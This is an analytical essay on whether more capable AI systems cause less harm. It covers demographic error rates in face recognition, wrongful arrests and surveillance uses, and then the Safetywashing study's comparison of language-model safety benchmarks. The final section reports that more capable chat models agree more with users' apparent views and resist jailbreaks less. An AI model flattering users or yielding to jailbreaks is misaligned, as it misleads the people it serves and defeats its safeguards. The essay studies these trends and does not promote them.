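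Ordinary algorithms have also become accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a field of more than 350 one-to-one algorithms in March 2026. One that ranked 112th on border photos missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. Among the top performers, the French company Idemia said in 2026 that its new search algorithm made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry, according to Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*.

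These results strongly support the claim that capability reduces error rates, because failures fell 25-fold in eight years while the task stayed much the same. But a missed match doesn't always harm the person in the photo. It inconveniences a traveller at a gate, but it helps a fugitive or a dissident whom the police want to find. The most serious harm to innocent people, such as a wrongful arrest, comes from false matches. Better software can reduce those too, because its owner can raise the threshold for a match without missing many more people, though this may not benefit everyone equally.

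### The 2019 demographic study

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US police mugshots and photos from immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. They compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Only the mugshots had records of race, so for the other photos they used country of birth and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

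Most of the algorithms tested showed demographic differentials, meaning their error rates differed between groups. False match rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

On the good-quality application photos, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. On American mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. In searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots, many algorithms gave more false alarms for African American women.

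Missed matches followed a different pattern. They were least common for white and African American people in mugshots, but generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean in the poorer border photos. Photography explains much of this. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or points at a tall traveller's chin, produces a photo that is hard to match with a good one. Better lighting and camera placement can reduce this gap without changing the algorithm.

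NIST says the demographic gap in false matches appears even in well-lit portraits. It blames developers for not training their software on diverse enough faces or to equalise false matches across groups. Some critics have faulted NIST for using pictures much cleaner than those from real cameras, and it accepts that its collection can't cover every kind of poor image. Poor images might widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, so the gap isn't necessarily worse in real use.

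Nearly all systems use one threshold for everyone, so these differences in scores lead to differences in treatment. If an algorithm tends to give pairs of unrelated Nigerian women higher scores than pairs of unrelated Polish men, more of the Nigerian pairs will be wrongly matched. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that set a separate threshold for each group to equalise false match rates and then compare only missed matches. This procedure hides the differences in false match rates, which are the larger problem.

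There were exceptions. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and some accurate search algorithms had no detectable demographic gap in false alarms. NIST noted in its summary of the study that the most equitable search algorithms also ranked among the most accurate. This suggests that an algorithm can be both accurate and equitable, but it doesn't show that achieving one ensures the other.

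### Absolute gaps and ratios

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, read the same data more favourably, noting that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Both readings can be right, because the ratio between two groups' error rates can be large even when the absolute gap is small.

Take two groups and two versions of an imaginary algorithm:

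| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group A | 5% | 0.2% |
| Error rate, group B | 10% | 0.4% |
| Absolute gap | 5 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 |

The absolute gap has shrunk 25-fold, but the ratio hasn't changed. For a member of group B who faces one check, the absolute error rate matters most. It has fallen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 250, so that person is much safer, even though someone in group A is safer still. The absolute rate is the right measure for a harm such as being locked out of a phone, where a second attempt usually fixes the problem.

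The ratio determines how the remaining errors are split between the groups. If an agency checks equal numbers from each group, group B suffers two thirds of the errors with either version. That matters for discrimination, especially when the consequences are grave. If false matches lead to police questioning, members of group B can fairly object to facing twice the risk from the same search, however small the risk has become.

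Heavier use can still cancel the reduction in the number of errors. If an agency ran 25 times as many checks with the newer version, both groups would suffer as many errors as before.

The trade body's 1% figure is less reassuring when the software searches a database. In a NIST example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the software never matches a woman to a man. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, the simple approximation predicts 200 false alarms for the women and eight for the men. About one woman in five would set off a false alarm, even though both false match rates are at least a thousand times lower than 1%.

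NIST's remedy is to set the threshold based on the group with the most false alarms. This protects that group without any advance in the software, but the system then misses more true matches. A more accurate algorithm reduces those added misses, so capability helps here only if the operator chooses to set the threshold this way.

### Whether the gaps have shrunk

In 2022 NIST published NISTIR 8429, another report on demographic differentials, which compared ways to summarise them. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes the measure NIST favoured, which divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product. If all groups have the same rate, the score is 1. If three groups have rates of 1, 10 and 100 per million, the geometric mean is 10 per million and the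 score is 100 divided by 10, or 10.

For false non-matches, most algorithms scored between 1 and 2. For false matches, scores ran from about 6 to over 300. Comparing these scores with the factors of 10 to 100 from 2019 doesn't show a trend, because the 2019 factors compare one group with another, while the newer scores compare the worst group with an average. In the example with three rates, the 2019 method gives 100 and the newer one gives 10.

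As NIST itself discussed, an algorithm with almost no errors for one group and few for another can score worse on this measure than an algorithm with many errors for both. For this reason, NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, its page of results for one-to-one algorithms, lists the actual error rates for the best and worst groups as well as several ratios.

More recent results vary widely between developers. In two examples that NIST gave in December 2025, one search algorithm raised about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another raised no more than three times as many for any group. NIST says that some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019, but that leading algorithms still generally make more errors for some groups than for others. Grother (2024) listed false matches across demographic groups among the problems that many developers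 had not solved.

Comparing versions from the same developer is a better test of progress than comparing different companies. A chart in NIST's guide covers 38 search algorithms, all tested on the same database of about 350,000 people. NIST set each threshold so that about 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women returned a false match. The table gives the share of searches for other women that wrongly returned a woman from the same region. The figures are approximate because the chart gives rounded logarithms.

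| Developer and versions | East Asian women | South Asian women | West African women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank One, 014 to 015 | 5% to 3% | 3% to 1.3% | 0.6% to 0.3% |
| Innovatrics, 008 to 009 | 13% to 13% | 8% to 8% | 3% to 3% |
| NEC, 3 to 008 | 1% to 3% | 2% to 1.6% | 2.5% to 1.3% |
| S1, 004 to 005 | 8% to 16% | 6% to 13% | 4% to 8% |

The rate for Eastern European women is fixed at 0.2%, so a higher rate for another group means a larger ratio between the two. Rank One's later version narrowed the gap for all three groups, and Innovatrics's left it unchanged. NEC's halved the rate for West African women but tripled it for East Asian women. S1's doubled the rate for every group in the table. A new version therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. These developers may not have made their software worse overall, because a version with more false alarms may still find more of the people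 who are in the database.

Idemia did well on this measure. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports the company's 2022 claim that its one-to-one algorithm had near-identical false match rates across groups. In NIST's chart, version 010 of Idemia's search algorithm had a false alarm rate of about 0.5% for the worst-affected group. This was around eight times its rate for Eastern European men, so the search results were not near-identical across groups.

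Grother's June 2026 talk included false match rates for a single one-to-one algorithm, which Innovatrics submitted in March 2023: about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. NIST had set the algorithm's threshold for a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and compared people with others of the same sex, age group and country. A summary of the meeting, Liguori (2026), in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, repeats the highest and lowest of these rates as if they described face recognition in general.

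The algorithm's worst rate is over 200 times its best, which is a serious fault. That ratio doesn't measure the gap in the best software of 2026, and it isn't evidence that the industry hasn't improved since 2019. Together, the results suggest that absolute error rates have fallen and a few developers have made their ratios small, but nobody has shown a steady fall in ratios across the industry.

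### Gender classification, age estimation and the effect of audits

People often confuse these results with those of *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested gender classification. A gender classifier labels the person in a single photo male or female, while a face recognition algorithm compares two photos and has no built-in list of categories. Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited studies of gender classification as proof that face recognition was inaccurate.

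Buolamwini and Gebru tested classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. For darker-skinned women, the classifiers were wrong 20.8%, 34.7% and 34.5% of the time respectively. For lighter-skinned men, none was wrong more than 0.8% of the time. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on those men, so its error rate for darker-skinned women can't be expressed as a multiple of its rate for lighter-skinned men.

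Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Error rates for the same group were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, about as high as the named companies' rates had been in the first audit.

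This is the best available evidence that public criticism made a difference. All five companies could draw on the same general advances in machine learning, yet the three that had been publicly criticised did better on the group the criticism concerned. But five companies is a small sample, and nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they might have improved from even worse results. The three named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used and could have concentrated on those. NIST's sealed collection avoids this last problem.

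Age estimation software guesses how old someone is from one photo, without identifying them, for example to stop children buying alcohol. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. That is encouraging for age checks, but it isn't evidence about false matches between strangers.

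The large fall in missed matches can't owe much to demographic audits, because most of it had happened by 2018, when *Gender Shades* had just appeared and NIST's own demographic study was a year away. Neural networks and larger training sets are a much more likely cause. NIST's public rankings may also have helped by rewarding accurate companies, though they ranked overall accuracy rather than demographic gaps.

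General accuracy explains the gaps in false matches less well, because even the most accurate algorithm can have large ones. Grother's example is an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020, which he described in a talk as the most accurate. At a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 1 in 33,000, its rate for the worst group was about 1 in 150. Some Chinese algorithms still do well on Chinese faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. NIST calls this a possible explanation, since it doesn't see the training data and didn't test for causes.

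No developer has trained otherwise identical algorithms with and without more varied faces and submitted both to a sealed test, so any percentage split between general progress and targeted repair would be a guess. The evidence fits the view that general progress reduced errors for nearly everyone, while even treatment of demographic groups depended more on whether a developer worked on it. For the split hypothesis, this means that greater capability can reduce total harm from errors while leaving an unfair share of it with the same people.

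### The delay before better software reaches users

Even a large improvement in NIST's tests helps people only after an agency installs the newer algorithm. NIST warned in 2018 that users would need to update their technology, and Grother still listed old algorithms as a risk in his 2026 talk. He advised buyers to write contracts that allow regular replacement. He also warned against using software on images it can't handle. In one of his examples, shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels produced a high similarity score for two different people.

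A British test shows how long the delay can be. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's counterpart to NIST, examined the algorithm that police used to search photographs in the Police National Database, and the government published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the false alarm rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

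The rate for Black people was almost 140 times that for white people, a gap as large as the bad cases in NIST's 2019 study. That study also found accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false alarms, so British police were using software with a fault that some developers had avoided at least six years earlier. The two laboratories used different photographs, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

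Raising the threshold could have reduced the harm sooner. *The Guardian* reported that police leaders did raise it after learning of the problem, but reversed the decision the following month because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, so the complaint had some basis, but the reversal left Black and Asian people with most of the risk. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that independent testers had found could run without statistically significant bias.

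## Face recognition in use: wrongful arrests and accurate surveillance

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two daughters. They believed he had stolen watches from a shop that he says he last visited in 2014. It was the first wrongful arrest based on face recognition to become widely known in the United States, and it is one of the best documented because Williams sued.

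### The arrest of Robert Williams

A thief took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit in October 2018. A security camera filmed him from above, and his baseball cap shaded his face. Williams's lawyers hired Michael King, an engineer who had run biometrics research for American intelligence agencies, to reconstruct what happened next. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, King (2023) writes that the face in the image police used for their search was only about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Software companies had told him that some of their systems could handle 35 pixels between the eyes if the photo was otherwise nearly ideal.

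The Michigan State Police ran the search in March 2019. Two algorithms, from Rank One and NEC, each compared the image with about 49 million others and returned 243 candidates, as the system always did when it returned any. The FBI's separate system returned nobody. Williams's expired driving licence photo came ninth on the Rank One list. His current licence photo was in the same database, but neither algorithm returned it. That should have made the match look doubtful.

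An analyst picked Williams from the 486 candidates. Of the 13 facial features listed on her form, she could compare only five without noting an obstruction. Her supervisor saw only the two photos and approved the match within four minutes. The report they sent to Detroit carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification and not grounds for arrest.

The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed for Williams, says that a shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face. The detective failed to get an identification from anyone who had been in the shop. He arranged a photo lineup for a security contractor who had only watched the video and already knew from police about the face recognition match. She chose Williams while looking at a still from the same video. The detective's warrant request reported a face recognition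 "hit" and didn't mention that she had not witnessed the theft. These are one side's allegations, but Detroit later paid Williams $300,000 and changed its rules.

A better algorithm might have put the thief at the top of the list if his photo was in the database, which nobody has established. If it wasn't, a system set to return 243 faces would still have returned 243 wrong ones. A check that rejected such a poor image would have been more useful, and King thinks poor image quality is a reasonable explanation for why the FBI's search returned nothing. No algorithm would have made the detective check Williams's alibi that he was driving home from work at the time.

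### Nijeer Parks and Christopher Gatlin

In 2019, a shoplifting suspect in Woodbridge, New Jersey, left behind a fake Tennessee driving licence. Two witnesses said its photo matched the man they had seen (CNN, 2021). According to Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU's New Jersey branch, an officer photographed the licence with his phone and emailed the picture to investigators in New York State. One of them cropped it, altered it slightly to make it clearer and ran a search, which returned Nijeer Parks as the only candidate. The Woodbridge detective replied "that's him" within half an hour.

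The detective's warrant application cited a "high profile comparison", a term with no established meaning. A prosecutor and a judge approved it, and Parks spent ten days in jail. Police had fingerprints and DNA from the scene, which pointed to another potential suspect, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

Better software would have been more likely to help Parks than Williams. The original image in Parks's case was a portrait, and a more accurate program might have given him a score too low to report. But the software had to work from an edited phone picture of a fake document, and police could have avoided the arrest without better software by following up on the fingerprints.

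Christopher Gatlin's case began with an assault on a security guard, Michael Feldman, at a train station near St. Louis in December 2020. Months later, a detective used face recognition software to compare a still from a blurry video with more than 250,000 police mugshots. The attacker's face was under a hood and partly behind a surgical mask. The software returned several people, including Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the station.

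Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and told officers he remembered very little. Body-camera footage of his photo lineup shows him putting Gatlin's picture aside and pointing to another man, then saying he wasn't sure. A detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge excluded the identification from evidence and prosecutors dropped the charges.

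Software that rejected the image in Gatlin's case would have stopped the process at the first step. But rejecting images isn't a reliable safeguard if police are determined to get a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a detective whose surveillance image produced no results. He thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he searched with a photo of Harrelson instead.

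Police forces beyond these three also failed to corroborate matches. The Washington Post found 23 departments with records detailed enough to show whether officers had confirmed their matches, and 15 of them had arrested people without independent evidence. Biometric Update, a trade publication, took the findings as a sign that the problem was police work, not the biometrics. That is largely right about these cases, but software that always returns a candidate also gives careless officers a suspect they would not otherwise have had.

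### Lookalikes and human review

As with the casino's list of cheats, a search of a larger database is more likely to find a stranger who resembles the suspect. If one person in a million looks enough like a suspect to fool a careful observer, a database of 250,000 other people has about a 22% chance of containing at least one lookalike, and a database of 49 million would contain about 49. Michigan's collection would contain fewer because it held several photos of some people.

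Better software can make these lookalikes more convincing. A poor algorithm may rank people highly because their photos have similar lighting or camera angles to the suspect's, and a human reviewer can dismiss many of them at a glance. A good algorithm relies more on the face, so the strangers it ranks highest look like the suspect. It is also better at ranking the right person above them, so the danger is greatest when the right person isn't in the database or the image has too little detail to distinguish that person from the lookalikes.

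A photo lineup can then seem to confirm a false match. Police normally place a suspect among other people who fit the witness's description. If face recognition chose the suspect, that person is the closest lookalike among thousands or millions of people, while the others only fit the description. A witness can pick the suspect in good faith because of the same resemblance the software found, so the choice doesn't independently confirm the match. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way.

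Human reviewers of candidate lists make many mistakes even with good photos. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White et al., 2015) tested people on lists from a system that screened Australian passport applications. Participants had to decide which candidate, if any, was the person in a photo. They were wrong more than half the time for adults and over 60% of the time for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate but still made many errors.

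The passport lists were short and the photos clear, while the Michigan analyst had 486 candidates and a tiny, shadowed face. No comparable study has measured how often police analysts make mistakes under those conditions. The order of a list can also mislead reviewers. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match if the print appeared near the top of a computer's list. Bainbridge's work on industrial operators would lead us to expect this kind of excessive trust in automation.

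Requiring a human to confirm each match therefore removes fewer errors than it seems to. The Federation of American Scientists notes that algorithms tend to fail on faces that people also find difficult, and that adding a less accurate reviewer's judgment can make the combined result worse than the algorithm's alone. A reviewer is more useful for checking evidence the software doesn't have, such as a suspect's height. New York police have detailed rules for face recognition. They still arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a lineup, even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the person the victim described.

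### Rite Aid

Shops have caused similar harm without police analysts or warrants. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. When the system matched a customer's face to a photo on the company's list, it alerted staff, who followed customers, searched them, ordered some to leave and called the police on others. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

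In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, filed a complaint alleging that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, had filled its list with poor photos and had not properly trained staff to handle alerts or warned them about false matches. During one five-day period, a single photo on the list set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. Some of these alerts were almost certainly false, since one person could hardly have visited all those stores in that time, but Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false alerts. The company disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

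Where Rite Aid installed face recognition determined who bore the risk of false accusations. According to the FTC, about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system as stores in areas where white people were the largest group. Even an algorithm with equal error rates for every race would have produced far more false accusations there. The FTC said that false matches were also more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

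Errors caused this harm, because Rite Aid wanted to identify particular people and the system often flagged someone else. A better algorithm would have reduced the harm more directly than in the police cases, since staff acted on alerts within minutes, without an investigation that could catch mistakes. Better photos and a stricter threshold would also have helped, and Rite Aid could have used both with its existing software.

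### How many wrongful arrests there have been

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives the latest count, 15 known cases in the United States as of June 2026. The man in the title, Robert Dillon, lived five hours from the scene of the crime. According to the ACLU's account of the lawsuit, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, police left evidence in his favour out of their warrant application: the suspect was a regular at the restaurant where the crime took place, and a search of number plate records had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby.

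The Washington Post had counted eight cases in January 2025, but the rise to 15 doesn't show that wrongful arrests became more frequent, because a case can be reported years after the arrest. Police arrested Gatlin in 2021, and his case wasn't reported until the Post's investigation more than three years later. The true total is almost certainly higher than 15, because a case becomes known only if someone discovers that police used the software. For an earlier investigation, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Post asked more than 100 departments for records of arrests involving face recognition, and only 30 supplied them. One Florida department asked officers, in a message attached to every search result, not to document the lead.

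Police use of face recognition is even harder to trace when a private party runs the search. A lawyer at the Innocence Project told The Daily Record (2026) that companies and private investigators commonly share information from face recognition searches with police. A defendant may then learn only that someone "identified" them.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 15 cases, because there is no national record of how many searches police run. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it. The race of the people arrested is also not a measure of bias in the algorithms. Seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black, which fits the pattern of false matches in NIST's tests, but Black Americans are also overrepresented in many mugshot collections, and a group with more faces in a database will have more lookalikes there.

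In the Post's eighth case, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as a man filmed in a Miami bank, where he was cashing a legitimate cheque. The bank had given police the wrong clip, so even a perfect algorithm would have led them to him. He spent three days in jail for somebody else's fraud.

### What accurate recognition makes possible

Russia's use of face recognition against protesters is unusually well documented, partly because of a European Court of Human Rights case about Nikolay Glukhin's solo demonstration in the Moscow underground. In August 2019 he travelled there with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the underground a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of the demonstration. Russia did not explicitly deny using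 face recognition, and the European court concluded that police had used it, partly because they had identified him so quickly. The European court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that Moscow's face recognition cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police also used the cameras to detain known activists before they could reach a demonstration.

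Live searches of this kind require very low error rates. If police search for 1,000 activists on an underground system that carries six million other passengers a day, the software must compare each passenger with each activist. If it falsely matches one pair in a million, it will raise about 6,000 false alarms a day, far too many for police to follow up. At one in a billion, it will raise about six. The improvement spares thousands of innocent passengers from being stopped, but it also makes the search for activists practical.

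Accurate face recognition can also help private individuals harass people. FindFace, a public website from the Russian company NtechLab, let people use a photo of a stranger to find that person's social media profile. In 2016, members of a Russian message board used it to identify women who had appeared in pornography, then harassed them and contacted their families. NtechLab later supplied software for Moscow's cameras.

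Immigration enforcement in the United States is a more disputed example. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face in the street, and the app searches about 200 million images for a match and returns a name, a date of birth and possible immigration status. Without the app, an agent would need fingerprints or a lot of time to identify a stranger with no documents. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

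ICE's supporters would call this ordinary law enforcement, and whether a correct match counts as misuse depends on what one thinks of the arrests that follow. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had also given two different wrong names for one detained woman. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 100 wrong identifications over 100,000 scans, some of which could lead agents to detain American citizens.

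The Moscow and ICE cases show how harm can depend on accuracy, but not how fast harm grows as accuracy improves. Nobody has compared a police force using weak software with the same force using strong software. The difference between Moscow and a city with few such arrests probably depends more on political decisions about whom to pursue than on the choice of algorithm.

### The argument against fixing bias alone

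Some critics concluded from uses like these that making face recognition work equally well for everyone was the wrong aim. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein responded to campaigns to make the technology better at recognising Black faces. He argued that police and prisons already treated Black people unjustly, so he had no reason to support technology that helped the state identify and watch them.

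Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum (2018) argued in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that treating bias as a technical problem draws attention away from whether to build a system at all. Fixing the bias can also do harm, because developers who need more varied faces have a reason to collect more people's photos. In *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI*, Luke Stark (2019) compared the technology to a material so dangerous that only a few tightly controlled uses could justify it. He argued that sorting people by their faces encourages racial classification even when the software works perfectly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also considers the technology too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

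Hassein's argument is strongest where software fails to recognise people it has seen before, since those failures hide them from the police. But the largest gaps in NIST's tests were in false matches, which bring innocent people under suspicion. Closing those gaps would directly protect people like Williams. The critics' worry remains, because police would also have fewer false leads to chase, but it is easier to identify who benefits than Hassein suggests.

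Defenders of face recognition reply that accuracy also helps victims. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and American investigators have used it to find children sold for sex. It can also clear suspects. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that lawyers for Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged over a fatal car crash, had used Clearview AI to find a witness who had pulled him from the passenger seat. Prosecutors then dropped the case. But defence lawyers seldom have the same access to the software as police, and nobody has weighed these benefits against the harms.

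Another reply is that governments can keep the useful applications and forbid the rest. Maryland allows police to use face recognition only for certain serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require a warrant. News From The States reports that, according to Dillon's lawsuit, at least 20 American jurisdictions have banned the technology. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit's settlement with Williams prohibits arrests based only on a match, or on a lineup that directly follows one.

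Such rules work only if police follow them. According to the complaint in Williams's case, Detroit stopped allowing face recognition for non-violent thefts more than three months before his arrest, but officers arrested him anyway on the basis of the earlier search. Rules also offer little protection when the government itself wants the surveillance. By the time the European court ruled for Glukhin, Russia had left the human rights convention that the court enforces.

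## Comparisons across language models: which measures improve with capability

Comparing language models requires a general capability score because they do many jobs, unlike face recognition software, which does only one and whose accuracy is therefore a fair measure of its capability.

### The method of the Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues built such a score in *Safetywashing*, whose title is their word for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) made this easy because a model's score would rise with its general ability.

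They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, called the first principal component. A model's capability score is its value on this component. The component accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, from the Qwen series, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

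Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The result, called the capabilities correlation, is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. The researchers set up every safety test so that a higher score means a safer model.

Suppose four invented models take two capability tests and two safety tests:

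| Model | Reading | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.84 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.76 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 0.76 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 1.84 | 60 | 40 |

The reading scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15.8, so model A's 40 becomes a standardised score of −1.26. Its maths score likewise becomes −1.34. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component weights them equally. The capability score is the sum of the two standardised scores divided by √2, which is −1.84 for model A.

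The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. On resistance to flattery, the two weaker models did best. Σd² is 18 and ρ is −80%.

A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. If the four truthfulness scores had been 30, 32, 31 and 33, the correlation would still be 80%, although model D would hardly be more truthful than model A. This matters for MACHIAVELLI, a test in the study that counts harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games. Its capabilities correlation was −50%, but the scores barely changed between models.

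### What improved and what got worse

The table gives the main results for the chat models and for 27 base models. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model with further training, which often includes training to refuse harmful requests.

| Test | A higher score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics (ETHICS) | Better recognition of moral considerations | 82% | 70% |
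| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Fewer common misconceptions | 81% | 70% |
| Bias (Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ Ambiguous) | Less stereotyping or unequal treatment | 33%, 28%, −37% | 14%, −32%, 31% |
| Calibration error | Confidence closer to actual accuracy | 20% | 3% |
| Jailbreaks (GCG, human-written, TAP) | More attacks resisted | −28%, −31%, −43% | −62%, −79%, −79% |
| Sycophancy | Less agreement with the user's apparent views | −67% | −66% |
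| Hazardous knowledge (chemistry, cybersecurity, biology) | Fewer correct answers on dangerous topics | −81%, −86%, −88% | −91%, −88%, −93% |

The average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 68% for chat models. The tests of truthfulness and knowledge of ethics therefore correlated with general ability at least as strongly as the capability tests did with each other. Ren and colleagues consider correlations below 40% low.

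The calibration row gives the correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge exam, while the other rows give the correlation with the capability score. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The correlation depends heavily on how calibration is measured. Researchers often use the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 96%. Suppose one model is always 50% confident and right 50% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero. But the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, and lower is better. A company could therefore report the second model as better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

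The table fits the split hypothesis less well than it first appears to. It seems to fit because truthfulness improves with capability, while more capable models resist misuse less and have more dangerous knowledge.

Bias is the clearest exception. If unfair treatment is an error, it should decrease as models improve, and scores on the bias tests should correlate with capability much as truthfulness does. But none of the three bias correlations is statistically significant by the usual standard, which for 26 models requires a correlation stronger than roughly 39% in either direction. Classifying bias as a misaligned goal doesn't make the results fit the hypothesis, because the correlations aren't clearly negative either.

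The BBQ test helps to explain this. One of its questions might describe a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, and ask which of them was bad with phones. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't include the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. In the second version it does, and the capabilities correlation for that version was 77%. More capable models are better at finding an answer in the text, but not at recognising when nobody can tell. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for using the second version as a measure of safety.

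The result for hazardous knowledge follows almost entirely from how the test is scored. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model loses safety points for each correct answer. Reversing the scoring would change the correlation with capability from −88% to 88%, about what one would expect from any science exam. Ren and colleagues skip the usual arguments about this test because they consider the negative correlation obvious. The test also measures only what the model knows, and only trials with human participants can show how much that knowledge helps an attacker.

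A weaker form of the same objection applies to the favourable results at the top of the table. TruthfulQA and ETHICS are also largely tests of knowledge. Ren and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA measures little more than accuracy, and a model that can recognise an act as wrong may still do it. So the most striking figures at both ends of the table have much the same cause, which is that more capable models know more.

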